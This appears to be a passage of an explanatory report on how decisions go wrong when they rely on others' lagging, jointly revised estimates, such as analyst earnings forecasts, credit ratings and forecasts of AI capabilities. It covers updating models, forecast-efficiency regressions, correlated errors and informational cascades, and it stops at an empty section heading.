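# Decisions that rely on other people's estimates when those estimates lag and are revised together

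## What it means to decide by someone else's estimate

Many decisions depend on someone else's estimate. Investors use analysts' earnings forecasts, pension funds use credit ratings, and AI companies use forecasts of what their next models will be able to do. These estimates are often good enough, and using them saves a lot of work. Problems arise when many of them are out of date and wrong in the same direction, and their producers correct them at about the same time, because everyone who relied on them may then have to act simultaneously.

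This report returns to three examples. A fund buys shares that are cheap relative to the profits analysts expect. A pension fund may hold only bonds that a rating agency has graded above a certain level, and must sell any that fall below it. An AI developer starts building safeguards against misuse of a dangerous AI ability once forecasters estimate that it is a year away.

All three examples are close to practice. Twice a year, the index company MSCI sorts shares into "value" and "growth" indexes, using expected earnings divided by price as one of three equally weighted measures of value (MSCI, 2023). *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner) shows that bond funds commonly write ratings into their mandates, the documents that limit what a manager may buy. Its sample consists of mutual funds, but it cites an earlier survey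 that found the same practice among large managers working for pension plans. The third example is simpler than any actual policy, but *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), an overview of developers' policies, reports that Anthropic made informal predictions of whether a model would cross a danger threshold before the next round of tests. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides for forecasts of how much computing power would take a model past such a threshold.

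### The parts of the decision

The person deciding cares about a true quantity θ, such as next year's profit, the chance that a borrower defaults, or the date on which an AI model can do some task. That person does not observe θ and has only e, someone else's estimate of it. A rule turns the estimate into an action, a = r(e). The rule may be smooth, as when a fund holds more of a share the cheaper it looks, or it may be a threshold rule, which requires a set action once e crosses a stated value c. The pension fund and the AI developer both follow threshold rules.

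With several estimators, write eᵢ for the estimate of the i-th one and ē for the consensus estimate, their average or median. Each estimate then splits into three pieces:

eᵢ = θ + s + uᵢ

Here s is the error that all the estimators share, and uᵢ is the error specific to estimator i. Averaging the estimates largely cancels the individual errors but leaves s unchanged.

A revision is a change in an estimate of the same quantity from one date to the next. The input to a decision rule can also change without a revision. MSCI (2026), for example, calculates expected earnings per share over the coming twelve months by averaging the analysts' consensus forecasts for the current and next fiscal years, weighted according to M, the number of months left in the current year: (M × EPS₁ + (12 − M) × EPS₂) / 12. In one of MSCI's examples, the forecasts are 0.64 and 0.74 and eleven months remain, which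 gives 0.648. A month later the formula gives 0.657 even if no analyst has changed a forecast, because the twelve-month period has moved forward. In a joint revision, many estimators change their estimates of the same quantity in the same direction within a short time.

Lag is the time by which an estimate trails the information already available. A simple way to write it is

eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + λ(xₜ − eₜ₋₁)

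where x is the value that current information supports and λ is the updating rate, the share of the gap that closes in each period. With λ = 1 there is no lag. With λ = 1/4 a gap of 40 shrinks to 30 after one period and to 22.5 after two. A constant λ, then, produces a long run of small revisions in one direction. It does not produce a jump. For a jump, λ has to stay near zero for a while and then go close to one, which can happen when estimators wait for a scheduled report, or for one another, before they move.

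### Forecasts, ratings, measurements and prices

A forecast is an estimate of something that has not happened yet, so the person using it cannot check it until most of the time to act on it has passed.

A rating places something in one of a set of ordered grades. EU law defines a credit rating as "an opinion regarding the creditworthiness" of a borrower or a security, issued under a defined ranking system (*Article 3 Definitions*, from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator). It distinguishes ratings from credit scores, which a statistical model produces without substantial input from an analyst, and from opinions about a security's value. A bond can therefore deserve its high rating and still be overpriced.

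Even a measurement depends on a model that somebody supplied to connect the reading to the quantity. For a thermometer, that model is a calibration that turns the length of a column of liquid into degrees. For an AI benchmark, it is a much looser inference from test scores to ability, and METR's template acknowledges that simple benchmarks only approximate the capabilities that matter. Estimating harm from ability takes a further step. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes capabilities as "an indirect proxy for risk", so even a developer that forecasts an ability perfectly has only an estimate of the danger.

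A bond's market price is an estimate, made jointly by everyone who trades the bond, of what it will pay over its life. A fund that uses the price to judge whether the borrower will repay in eight years is therefore relying on other people's judgement as much as if it had read a rating. For small amounts, the price is also close to a fact about what the bond would sell for today, which is all a fund needs to know if it wants to sell a few bonds now.

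### Why people delegate the estimate

The obvious reason to use someone else's estimate is cost. Credit ratings cover many securities and are free to investors, as Baghai and colleagues point out, whereas analysing a few hundred borrowers requires a staff. Even the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) acknowledges that credit rating agencies (CRAs) offer economies of scale to smaller and less sophisticated investors, and that they sometimes see information from the borrower that investors cannot get.

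Accountability matters at least as much. The owner of the money cannot watch every trade the manager makes, but a mandate that names a rating sets a standard the owner can check and, if necessary, enforce in court. Managers know they can be held to it. In a 2008 case, investors sued Schwab for straying from the stated policies of its YieldPlus bond fund, and the company settled for $119 million. Baghai and colleagues found that 96 percent of the corporate bonds in funds with an investment-grade mandate carried an investment-grade rating.

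A contract or a law also needs a measure that both sides can specify in advance and neither can manipulate, which rules out terms like "sound bonds" or "the manager's honest opinion". This may explain why credit ratings remained in use after they were discredited in the 2008 financial crisis. US legislators told federal agencies to remove references to ratings wherever possible, yet the share of US bond funds using them in mandates rose from 90.0 percent in 2010 to 94.4 percent in 2020. In Europe, the share rose from 46.8 percent in 2012 to 65.8 percent in 2021. Baghai and colleagues interpret the trend as a sign that no practical alternative exists, though they acknowledge that competition between managers or convention could also explain it. If convention is the reason, funds could in principle switch together to another measure, such as market prices, and be no worse off.

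A less obvious motive for relying on someone else's estimate is to know what everyone else will do. A company that must renew its loans may survive if each lender expects the others to stay and fail if each expects them to leave. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, in *Credit ratings as coordination mechanisms*, argue that a rating gives companies and investors a focal point in such situations. Experiments by Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, support this idea. Where investment affected how the firms fared, ratings worked mainly by changing participants' beliefs about other investors, and less by changing their beliefs about the firms.

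Relying on someone else's estimate can do harm even in ordinary times. Michaely, Rubin and colleagues (2017), in *Lured by the Consensus*, ranked US stock analysts by their accuracy in the previous year, using data from 1992 to 2015, and found that the more accurate half tended to stay more accurate. Investors would have done well to follow that half, but share prices responded more strongly to earnings surprises measured against the plain consensus than to surprises measured against the better analysts' average. The paper suggests that investors may prefer a single number to the effort of judging which analysts are accurate. The Financial Stability Board (2010) described a similar problem in credit markets, where regulators' "seal of approval" for ratings had weakened banks' and investors' own ability to assess borrowers. People who stop making their own estimates also get worse at noticing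 when someone else's are out of date.

### Four ingredients of the failure

In this failure, estimates lag and share errors, decisions depend on a sharp cut-off or many users act alike, and losses lead to further losses or revisions. A hypothetical example shows what each of these contributes.

A hundred pension funds hold the bonds of one company. Agencies score its soundness from 0 to 100, and the funds may hold the bonds only if the score is 50 or above. Over ten months, the company's true soundness falls steadily from 60 to 40. The agencies keep their scores at 60 throughout, then all cut them to 40 in the same week. All hundred funds have to sell that week, to buyers who are in no hurry. The price collapses, the company can no longer renew its loans on terms it can afford, and its true soundness drops to 30, so the agencies cut their scores again.

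Without the lag, the scores would fall two points a month and pass below 50 in the sixth month. The funds would still sell together, but they would have watched the score approach the line for months, and the company would face the sale with a score of 48 instead of 40. Lag makes the correction larger and leaves less time to prepare for it. It can also make a sensible rule give the wrong result. Suppose a share costs 10 and analysts expect earnings of 0.65, a yield of 6.5 percent. Traders learn that earnings will be 30 percent lower, and the price falls to 7 before the analysts revise their forecast. The yield now appears to be 9.3 percent, so the fund that likes cheap shares buys more. Once the analysts cut their forecast to 0.455, the yield is 6.5 percent again, because the share never became cheaper relative to the earnings traders expected. If the AI developer needs ten months to build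 safeguards and the forecast jumps from 24 months away to five, it finishes five months late even though it followed its rule exactly.

Now suppose the agencies still lag but err separately. One catches up in the sixth month, another in the eighth and the last in the tenth. Each fund's mandate names a single agency, so the funds sell in three batches. Just as usefully, the first downgrade makes the agencies visibly disagree, which gives the remaining funds a reason to investigate for themselves. When the agencies share an error, they agree until the day they all move, so the funds get no such warning.

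The third ingredient is either a cut-off, which turns a small change in the estimate into a large action, or a crowd of users, whose modest actions add up to a large one. If mandates required holdings in proportion to the score, the cut from 60 to 40 would force the funds to sell a third of their bonds rather than all of them. If only one of the hundred funds had the rule, its sale would hardly move the price. The Financial Stability Board blamed both rating triggers that produce "cliff effects" and regulations that push large numbers of investors to act in the same way.

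Finally, suppose the company has no loans to renew for ten years. The forced sale still hurts the funds and gives buyers a bargain, but it doesn't weaken the company, so the agencies have no reason to cut its rating again. Similarly, one mistaken weather forecast may lead ten thousand households to cancel a picnic, but their cancellations don't affect the weather.

When the fourth ingredient is present, an error chain forms, in which one corrected estimate forces actions that cause further losses or revisions. In an informational cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information, which can lead to "complete blockage of learning" (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*).

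The pension fund fits the whole pattern best of the three opening examples. The AI developer's case can easily have the first three ingredients, but the fourth is less certain because a missed forecast does not by itself bring the next dangerous ability closer.

### Hard cases

A thermometer meets part of the definition. Its reading lags the air temperature by a minute or two, and thermometers from a bad factory batch share the same error. A hospital that discovers its thermometers all read half a degree low will correct them in a single afternoon and may have to re-examine many patients. But anyone can test a thermometer in ice water, and correcting it doesn't change a patient's temperature. When readings do affect the temperature, as with a thermostat, they normally steady it. Most measurement falls outside the definition for these reasons, though a test that users can't easily repeat,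 as may be the case for some tests of AI models, comes closer to meeting it.

A liquid market price has almost no lag, so it falls outside the definition even though it can meet the other three conditions. It can trigger forced sales, which lower the price and force more sales. This is a fire sale, a similar problem that needs a different remedy because a more recent estimate would not help. Market prices do fit the definition when trading is thin and the last quote is weeks old.

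Even a single expert's error can be shared, because what matters is whether the error is common to the decisions that rely on it. If a thousand users follow one expert, they all rely on the same error, and their estimates all change together when the expert publishes a revision. If the expert has only one client, whose actions affect nobody else, the error is an ordinary mistake.

The average of twenty forecasters who all read the same report is the most deceptive case because it looks safe. If the report is 10 points too high and the forecasters trust it, their forecasts will be close together and average about 10 points too high. *Implications of Herding Behavior for Earnings Estimation, Risk Assessment, and Stock Returns* argues that stock investors mistake such a narrow spread for low risk. When the publisher corrects the report, all twenty forecasts change together.

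An ordinary bad forecast can be just as wrong as estimates that lag and are revised together, but its user loses according to the size of the miss, and other people's forecasts miss in other directions. When estimates are revised together, large errors can reach all their users at once, and an average of past errors can hide this completely. For example, one group of forecasters might miss by 3 points every year, some high and some low, while another group is exactly right for nine years and then all miss by 30 points in the tenth. Both groups have an average error of 3 points over the decade. If the cut-off for a decision is 15 points from the usual value, the first group's errors never put a user on the wrong side of it, while the second group's errors put every user on the wrong side in the same year. Those users are forced to act when the forecasters correct their estimates, which is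 when the estimates become accurate again.

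## How far estimates trail events

### The lag in the simplest model

An estimate lags by three months if it equals the value supported by the information available three months ago. Someone relying on the estimate faces this lag plus any delay in the information itself. For example, economists who forecast US output know its actual level only up to the previous quarter.

The updating rule from the previous section, eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + λ(xₜ − eₜ₋₁), gives the size of the lag. Let x, the value that current information supports, grow by a fixed amount g each month, and write D for the gap that remains after an update. Over the next month the gap widens to D + g. The update then closes a share λ of it, which leaves (1 − λ)(D + g). The gap settles where it no longer changes from one month to the next:

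D = (1 − λ)(D + g), so D = g(1 − λ)/λ

Dividing this by g gives the lag in months, (1 − λ)/λ, which is three months when λ = 0.25. If x rises by 10 points a month, the estimate ends up 30 points too low, because each month adds 10 to the gap, making 40, and the update then removes a quarter of that. The gap takes time to build. Starting from an accurate estimate, it is 7.5 points after one month, 13.1 after two and 17.3 after three. Accuracy during a period without growth is therefore little guide to the error once growth begins.

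Many quantities grow by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. If the estimator closes a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentages, the same algebra applies and the lag is again three months. The faster the quantity grows, the further the estimate falls below the true value. The estimate is 2^(−3/4), or about 59 percent, of the true value when the quantity doubles every four months, and 2^(−3/2), or about 35 percent, when it doubles every two. An estimator who closes a quarter of the gap in ordinary units does somewhat better, at 68 and 53 percent, because the newest and largest values then have more weight.

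Forecasters who extrapolate a trend avoid this error while growth is steady. If x rises by 10 points a month, they add the 10 points in advance and are right every time. But they lag when the slope changes. Suppose growth picks up from 10 to 20 points a month, and each month a forecaster closes a quarter of the gap between the estimated slope and the true one. After one month the estimated slope is 12.5, so a forecast for a year ahead is 90 points too low, even if the forecaster knows today's level exactly. After six months it is still about 21 points too low. The revisions are also large, since a change of 2.5 in the estimated monthly slope moves the forecast for a year ahead by 30 points.

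### Finding a lag in past forecasts

Users can't see λ or x, but they can test for lag using only the forecaster's published numbers. If a forecast already contains everything the forecaster knew, the next revision reflects only news, so nobody can predict its direction. A forecaster who closes a quarter of the gap each time makes revisions that are predictable from earlier ones. A gap of 40 produces a revision of 10, then one of 7.5. In general, each revision is on average 1 − λ times the one before.

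Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast weakly efficient if past revisions do not help predict later revisions or errors. In 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, successive revisions were positively correlated. This test works only on successive forecasts of the same quantity, such as inflation in a particular quarter.

Correlated revisions reveal that a lag exists. To measure it, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2015, compared revisions with the errors that followed them. Let Fₜ be the average forecast of inflation in some future quarter and Eₜ the best forecast that current information allows. If forecasters close a share λ of the gap, the revision is λ(Eₜ − Fₜ₋₁) and the part still missing is (1 − λ)(Eₜ − Fₜ₋₁).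 The missing part is therefore always (1 − λ)/λ times the revision. Nobody observes Eₜ, but actual inflation differs from it only by later news, which is unpredictable and so acts as noise in a regression:

actual inflation − Fₜ = c + β(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + noise, with β = (1 − λ)/λ

A β of zero means no lag, while a positive β means that after forecasters raise their average forecast, inflation tends to exceed even the raised forecast. β equals (1 − λ)/λ, which is also the lag under steady growth, so β gives that lag in periods between forecasts.

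Coibion and Gorodnichenko analyzed data from 1969 to 2010 from the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. For inflation they found β = 1.23, which implies an updating rate of about 0.45 a quarter and a lag under steady growth of a little under four months. If each forecaster updates fully but only occasionally, the same β implies six to seven months between updates. The standard error is large, at 0.50, so the data are compatible with updating rates from about 0.3 to 0.8. When they pooled inflation with output, unemployment and other variables, they estimated faster updating, with about 60 to 70 percent of new information reaching the forecasts each quarter. In a separate survey covering twelve countries, β was positive in every country, ranging from 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain.

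Even rational forecasters may lag in this way, either because they look at the data only occasionally or because they look all the time but give new figures limited weight, as the figures are noisy. Both explanations lead to the same regression. Occasional looking would give every variable the same updating rate, but Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that rates differ between variables and that updating is slower where the figures are noisier, as the second explanation predicts. A lag caused by noisy figures is not a mistake, since forecasters who updated faster would be reacting to noise, but it affects someone with a threshold rule in the same way as a mistaken lag would.

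Forecasters may instead know better and deliberately revise slowly to look consistent to their clients, which would also produce a positive β. Coibion and Gorodnichenko argue against this explanation, noting that academic economists, who publish their forecasts, had a lower β than commercial banks, and that consumers answering an anonymous survey also lagged. But banks may have their own reasons to keep their forecasts consistent, so the comparison weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

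The updating rate also changes over time, which matters more for joint revisions. Forecasters updated faster and faster through the turbulent 1970s, until about 1983–84, then more slowly as the economy calmed down. They also speed up a few quarters into a recession. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found no important lag after the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose importance was obvious to everyone. A long calm followed by an unmistakable shock can therefore cause the sudden rise in λ that produces a jump.

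### Slow averages of jumpy forecasters

The evidence mostly suggests that individual forecasters overreact rather than respond slowly. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the same regression on 22 series of economic and financial forecasts, once for the consensus and once for individual forecasters. β was positive in 17 series for the consensus but negative in 14 for individuals. A negative β means that a forecaster who raised a forecast had usually raised it too far. For nominal GDP, β was 0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals.

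Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their consensus underreacts, because each sees only part of the picture. Suppose the news warrants a rise of 10 points, but each forecaster receives it with so much noise that a sensible one would move by only 40 percent of the signal. These forecasters move by 60 percent, which is 50 percent more than is justified and roughly the excess that Bordalo and colleagues estimate. A forecaster who receives a signal of 20 raises the forecast by 12, when the signal justifies only 8. Across the group the noise cancels, so the average signal is 10 and the average forecast rises by 6. The consensus is therefore 4 points short of what the forecasters' combined information warrants, even though each of them overreacted to their own signal.

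A consensus can fail an efficiency test even when no one overreacts and each forecaster does as well as their partial information permits. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, traces a version of this point to an exchange among economists in the early 1980s. Users should expect further revisions to the consensus in the same direction, but they should often expect a single forecaster's latest revision to be reversed.

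This pattern has exceptions. Bordalo and colleagues themselves found that individuals underreact when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates. Fuhrer studied individual answers in two surveys of professionals and one of consumers, and concluded that significant underreaction was the most robust feature of all three.

Later work suggests that whether forecasts underreact or overreact depends on the timing and the kind of news. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, report that expectations underreact at first to the main shocks behind the business cycle and overshoot later, so a test can find either result depending on which stage dominates. Taipliadis (2025), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, separates public from private news. Using stock analysts' forecasts of company revenue, he estimates that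 when news justifies a 1 percent increase, the average analyst falls short by 0.03 percentage points if the news is public and overshoots by 0.08 if it is private. Averaging many analysts' forecasts removes much of the private part, so the consensus is slow to reflect public news.

### Company analysts

Analysts who forecast company profits have long repeated their errors. In 1992, Abarbanell and Bernard found that analysts underreact to past earnings, and Ali, Klein and Rosenfeld found the same in annual forecasts. Most researchers have interpreted this as a failure to use available information. Markov and Tamayo (2006) objected that even a perfectly rational analyst would make such errors while learning how a company's earnings behave, and experienced analysts do underreact less.

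Analysts can trail events by revising late or by revising too little, and the two are easy to confuse. Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2018) largely separate them in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*. They used forecasts from I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' estimates, for fiscal years ending between 1989 and 2015, and included only forecasts issued within 45 days of a company's annual results. Fewer than 2 percent of these repeated an old number, so late revisions cannot explain much of the result. They found a β of 0.165 from one year to the next, which means that analysts in effect gave 14 percent weight to their forecast of a year earlier and 86 percent to current information. The equivalent quarterly weight on the old forecast is about 0.6, close to the 0.55 that Coibion and Gorodnichenko found for inflation.

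Individual analysts were slow too. Across 6,938 of them, the average weight on the old forecast was 16 percent, although more than a quarter overreacted. This differs from the pattern in most of the macroeconomic series that Bordalo and colleagues studied. It also counts against the view that analysts are rational but have different information, because in that case only their average forecast should lag. Taipliadis finds that analysts are slow mainly in responding to bad public news. They respond to good public news about correctly, and sometimes too much.

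Late revisions cause problems when forecasts are combined into a consensus. Bouchaud and colleagues avoided the ready-made I/B/E/S consensus because they could not tell how it treats old forecasts and feared that some would be stale. In a hypothetical case, ten analysts expect a company to earn 1.00 per share. Bad news then justifies 0.70, and they cut their forecasts to that figure one at a time. After four cuts, the average is 0.88 and the median is still 1.00. After six, the average is 0.82 and the median is 0.70. Neither average matches any analyst's forecast. The median stays put through the first four cuts and falls the full 0.30 over the next two, so a fund using it sees a sudden joint revision even though the analysts revised gradually.

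Copying may lengthen the lag if analysts wait for one another before revising their estimates. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that analysts' forecasts typically differ from actual earnings three to ten times as much as they differ from one another.

If investors think as analysts do, these lags should show up in share prices. Profitable companies tend to stay profitable, so analysts who respond too slowly to high profits will underestimate the next ones, and the share price will rise when the results arrive. To test this, Bouchaud and colleagues sorted companies by how slowly their analysts updated and then by cash flow relative to assets. Among companies with the slowest analysts, buying the fifth with the highest cash flow and selling short the fifth with the lowest earned 1.02 percent a month after adjustment for standard risk factors, compared with 0.51 percent among companies with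 the fastest analysts.

Investors could not have traded on exactly this difference, because the researchers measured each company's analysts over the whole period, including years after the trades would have been made. Their simulations indicate that this flaw made the result harder to find. The 0.51 percent is a bigger limit on the explanation, because cash flow still predicted returns in the fastest third of companies, even though they mostly had analysts who overreacted. Something other than slow forecasts must therefore account for part of the effect.

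### A good rule with a late input

Central banks provide the best-known case of a rule led astray by its input. The rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 sets a short-term interest rate from two numbers:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½(inflation − 2) + ½(output gap)

The output gap is the percentage difference between what an economy produces and its potential, the most it can produce without pushing up inflation. Economists cannot observe potential output, so they estimate it, usually from a trend. They often learn only years later that the trend has changed.

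The rule changes the interest rate by only half a point for each point of output gap, but a large error in the estimated gap can still move the rate by several points. Suppose inflation is 6 percent and the estimated output gap is −6 percent. The rule gives a rate of 2 + 6 + 2 − 3 = 7 percent. If economists later conclude that output was at its potential all along, the rate should have been 10 percent, so the central bank set it 3 points too low even though it followed the rule exactly.

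In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) found that Taylor's rule gives considerably different interest rates with the data available at the time than with the data as later revised. He also showed that judging past policy by revised data is misleading, because officials did not have those data when they made their decisions.

This matters most for the 1970s. Productivity growth in the United States slowed early in the decade, but estimates of potential output stayed close to the old trend for years, which is the extrapolator's error described above. Output seemed far below potential, which called for low interest rates, while inflation climbed. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000), Orphanides put the figures the US Commerce Department published at the time into Taylor's rule and got interest rates not greatly different from the actual ones.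 On this account, adopting the rule twenty years earlier would have done little to prevent the inflation.

Other economists blame the Federal Reserve's response rather than the data. Clarida, Galí and Gertler argued in 2000 that before 1979 the Fed raised interest rates by less than inflation rose, which lets inflation sustain itself regardless of the output gap. They relied on revised data, which Orphanides objects to, but his argument assumes that officials believed the Commerce Department's figures. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009) examined that assumption in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, using 1970s research on full employment and the natural rate of unemployment to reconstruct what economists then thought. They also argued that if a sound rule applied to the data of the time really does describe the policy of the 1970s, the rule is a poor guide for the future.

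Orphanides makes a strong case that late estimates were enough to make loose policy look right, but this doesn't show that they caused it. Officials could have set the same interest rates because they feared unemployment more than inflation, or because they doubted that higher rates would work. The data error probably explains some of the inflation of the 1970s, but we cannot determine how much by matching a rule to a historical interest rate. Some economists have concluded that central banks should use rules that need no output-gap estimate.

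### Why users cannot simply add the lag back

A user who knows that forecasts lag could correct them with Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression. If the consensus forecast of inflation rises from 3.0 to 3.4 percent, the user would add 1.23 × 0.4 to the new forecast and use 3.9 percent. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation by Crowe that such a correction would have reduced the mean squared error of consensus forecasts by about 5 percent between 2007 and 2009, which means the typical miss would have been about 2.5 percent smaller. The improvement is small, even though the lag looks large in the regression, because most of a forecast's error comes from news that nobody had when the forecast was made.

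Corrections also tend to look better in the data that produced them than in later data. Taipliadis reports that revisions predict errors poorly in periods not used to estimate the relationship, as Eva and Winkler reported for macroeconomic forecasts in 2023. He gets much better predictions by splitting each revision into a response to public news, a response to private news and a correction of the analyst's earlier view. This could help someone who has daily forecasts from many analysts, but few users of a published consensus do.

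To correct an estimate for its lag, the user needs to know the current rate of growth as well as the lag in months, but a lagging estimate does not show recent changes in that rate. Someone who knows that an estimate trails by three months, and believes the quantity doubles every four, will divide the estimate by 0.59. If the quantity has instead been doubling every two months over those three months, the corrected figure is still only 59 percent of the true value.

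The correction is least reliable when revisions are large. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022), a study of sales forecasts, found that errors grow with revisions only while the revisions are small or moderate, and concluded that large ones need separate treatment. The changing updating rate is another reason to doubt the correction after a large revision. If a shock is so visible that forecasters take it in completely and cut expected growth by 2 points, the usual correction will make their accurate forecast about 2.5 points too low.

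Central banks often have little basis for correcting early estimates of the output gap. In *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, Grigoli, Herman and colleagues found that economists at the International Monetary Fund tend to overestimate how far output is below potential, especially in recessions. A central bank could adjust for that average bias, but only a small share of the revisions was predictable, and the first estimates remained uncertain for several years, longer than a central bank can wait to set interest rates.

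A correction based on revisions has no effect until someone revises. In the previous section's example, forecasters put a dangerous AI ability 24 months away, then suddenly cut that to five. Before the cut, the corrected forecast would also have been 24 months. Once they made it, multiplying the revision by the coefficient from the inflation forecasts would subtract another 23 months, putting the ability's arrival a year and a half in the past.

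## Why a consensus can be wrong all at once

Because averaging leaves the shared error s untouched, a consensus of twenty forecasters can be about as unreliable as a consensus of two.

### How many independent estimates a consensus contains

Suppose n estimators have errors of the same typical size σ (the standard deviation), and the errors of any two have correlation r. If r is 0, one estimator's error reveals nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all make the same error. The squared sum of their errors has n terms that average σ², one for each estimator, and n(n − 1) terms that average rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives

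expected squared error of the average = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent estimates would have an expected squared error of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the first section's notation, r is the share of the squared error that comes from s, so r = 0.5 means that shared and individual errors are equally large. With r = 0.5 and 20 estimators, m is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more estimators hardly helps because m never exceeds 1/r, so even a thousand would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived upper bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that they tend to be "remarkably low".

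Correlations among professional forecasters are often higher than 0.5. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) compared averages of different numbers of forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2023. It estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The survey has had about 40 participants since 1990. For the shortest forecasts, their average is only about as informative as that of 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts instead of using one reduces the mean squared error by 16 percent, and averaging fifteen reduces it by only 18.5 percent. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula behind these figures also holds for the average correlation in a group where some pairs are more correlated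 than others. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, cites an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts within companies. At that level, the average forecast of any number of managers is at most about as informative as that of 1.7 independent ones.

A correlation measured in calm years can be far too low. The first section described forecasters who are right for nine years and then all miss by 30 points in the tenth. If twenty such forecasters also have individual errors of about 10 points every year, the correlation over the whole decade is 0.47, and the group is worth only 2.0 independent forecasters. Someone who measured the correlation after nine years would have found it near zero and concluded that the group was worth twenty.

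### Where shared errors come from

Forecasters can share an error because they copy one another, use the same data or models, or have the same incentives.

Using the same data leads people to make similar errors, even if they never see each other's work. Many company analysts start from guidance, which is a company's published forecast of its own earnings. In June 2020, early in the pandemic, Axios (2020) reported that 183 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had withdrawn their annual guidance or confirmed an earlier withdrawal. Only 48 had issued guidance for the second quarter, compared with a five-year average of 107. Analysts who had relied on guidance lost the same input within a few weeks of one another.

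Forecasters can also be wrong together because they use similar models. Diebold and colleagues point out that simple models, which project growth from its own recent past, are hard to beat, while inflation is complex enough to justify a wider range of models. Growth forecasters therefore have more reason than inflation forecasters to produce similar numbers, and their errors are more alike.

Incentives tend to push estimates in the same direction. Brokers' analysts have reasons to please the companies they cover. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that their forecasts were on average about 60 percent too high a year before the results, and still 10 percent too high a month before. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, link part of this optimism to business interests. Analysts gave more weight to favourable information when their employer later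 underwrote the company's securities (helped sell them to investors).

The cause of a shared error affects what a user can do about it. Forecasters who copy one another still have their own information, which a user could obtain by asking each of them before they see the others' answers. Asking separately doesn't help if the forecasters all read the same report. An error caused by incentives usually has a known direction, so a user can correct for some of it.

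### Informational cascades

Copying others can be sensible for each person and still leave the group badly informed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) demonstrated this with a simple model. Banerjee independently published a related model the same year and called the result herding.

Suppose lenders decide one after another whether to lend to a company, which is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. Each can see earlier lenders' decisions but not their evidence. A lender who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

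Asha goes first and follows her own evidence. If she lends, Ben infers that her evidence was good. He also lends if his own is good, but if it is bad, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin. If Asha and Ben both lent, Clara knows that Asha's evidence was good and that Ben's probably was. Together these outweigh one piece of bad evidence, so Clara lends even if her own evidence is bad. Others therefore can't infer her evidence from her loan. David is in the same position as she was, so he lends too, and so does everyone after him. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If Asha and Ben chose differently, their evidence must have differed too. It cancels out, leaving Clara in the same position as Asha was.

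When the company is sound, the probabilities for Asha and Ben are:

both lend: 0.7² + ½(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.595

both refuse: 0.3² + ½(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.195

In the remaining 21 percent of cases the process starts again with the next two lenders. Eventually lenders settle on the wrong choice in 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195) of sequences, or 24.7 percent. Long queues of lenders are therefore right about 75 percent of the time, hardly better than the 70 percent for one lender alone. If a hundred lenders pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand cases. The 24.7 percent figure assumes that lenders with balanced evidence toss a coin. If they follow their own evidence instead, a formula in the later survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues puts wrong cascades at 15.5 percent.

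Minor news can also easily reverse a cascade, even though the consensus looks stronger with every person who joins it. After the first two loans, the odds that the company is sound are 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1, and they are still 3 to 1 after a thousand more lenders have followed. One piece of private evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, so all those loans together provide only as much evidence as about 1.3 private pieces. If someone then publishes an unfavourable report that is right only 70 percent of the time, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, and the next lender with bad evidence refuses.

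The model applies best to decisions with few options. If each lender could choose an amount that matched their confidence, Clara could work out Ben's evidence from the size of his loan, and no cascade would form. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a continuous range of choices normally prevents cascades, although they can survive in special cases. In Banerjee's model, for example, people choose from a continuous range but gain nothing from a near miss. An analyst can move an earnings forecast by a cent, so the forecast can reveal a small difference in what the analyst knows. A recommendation to buy or sell has too few options to reveal such a difference, as does a decision about whether to revise at all. Cascades are therefore a more plausible explanation for agreement in recommendations and in decisions about whether to revise than in the forecasts themselves.

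### Do analysts copy one another?

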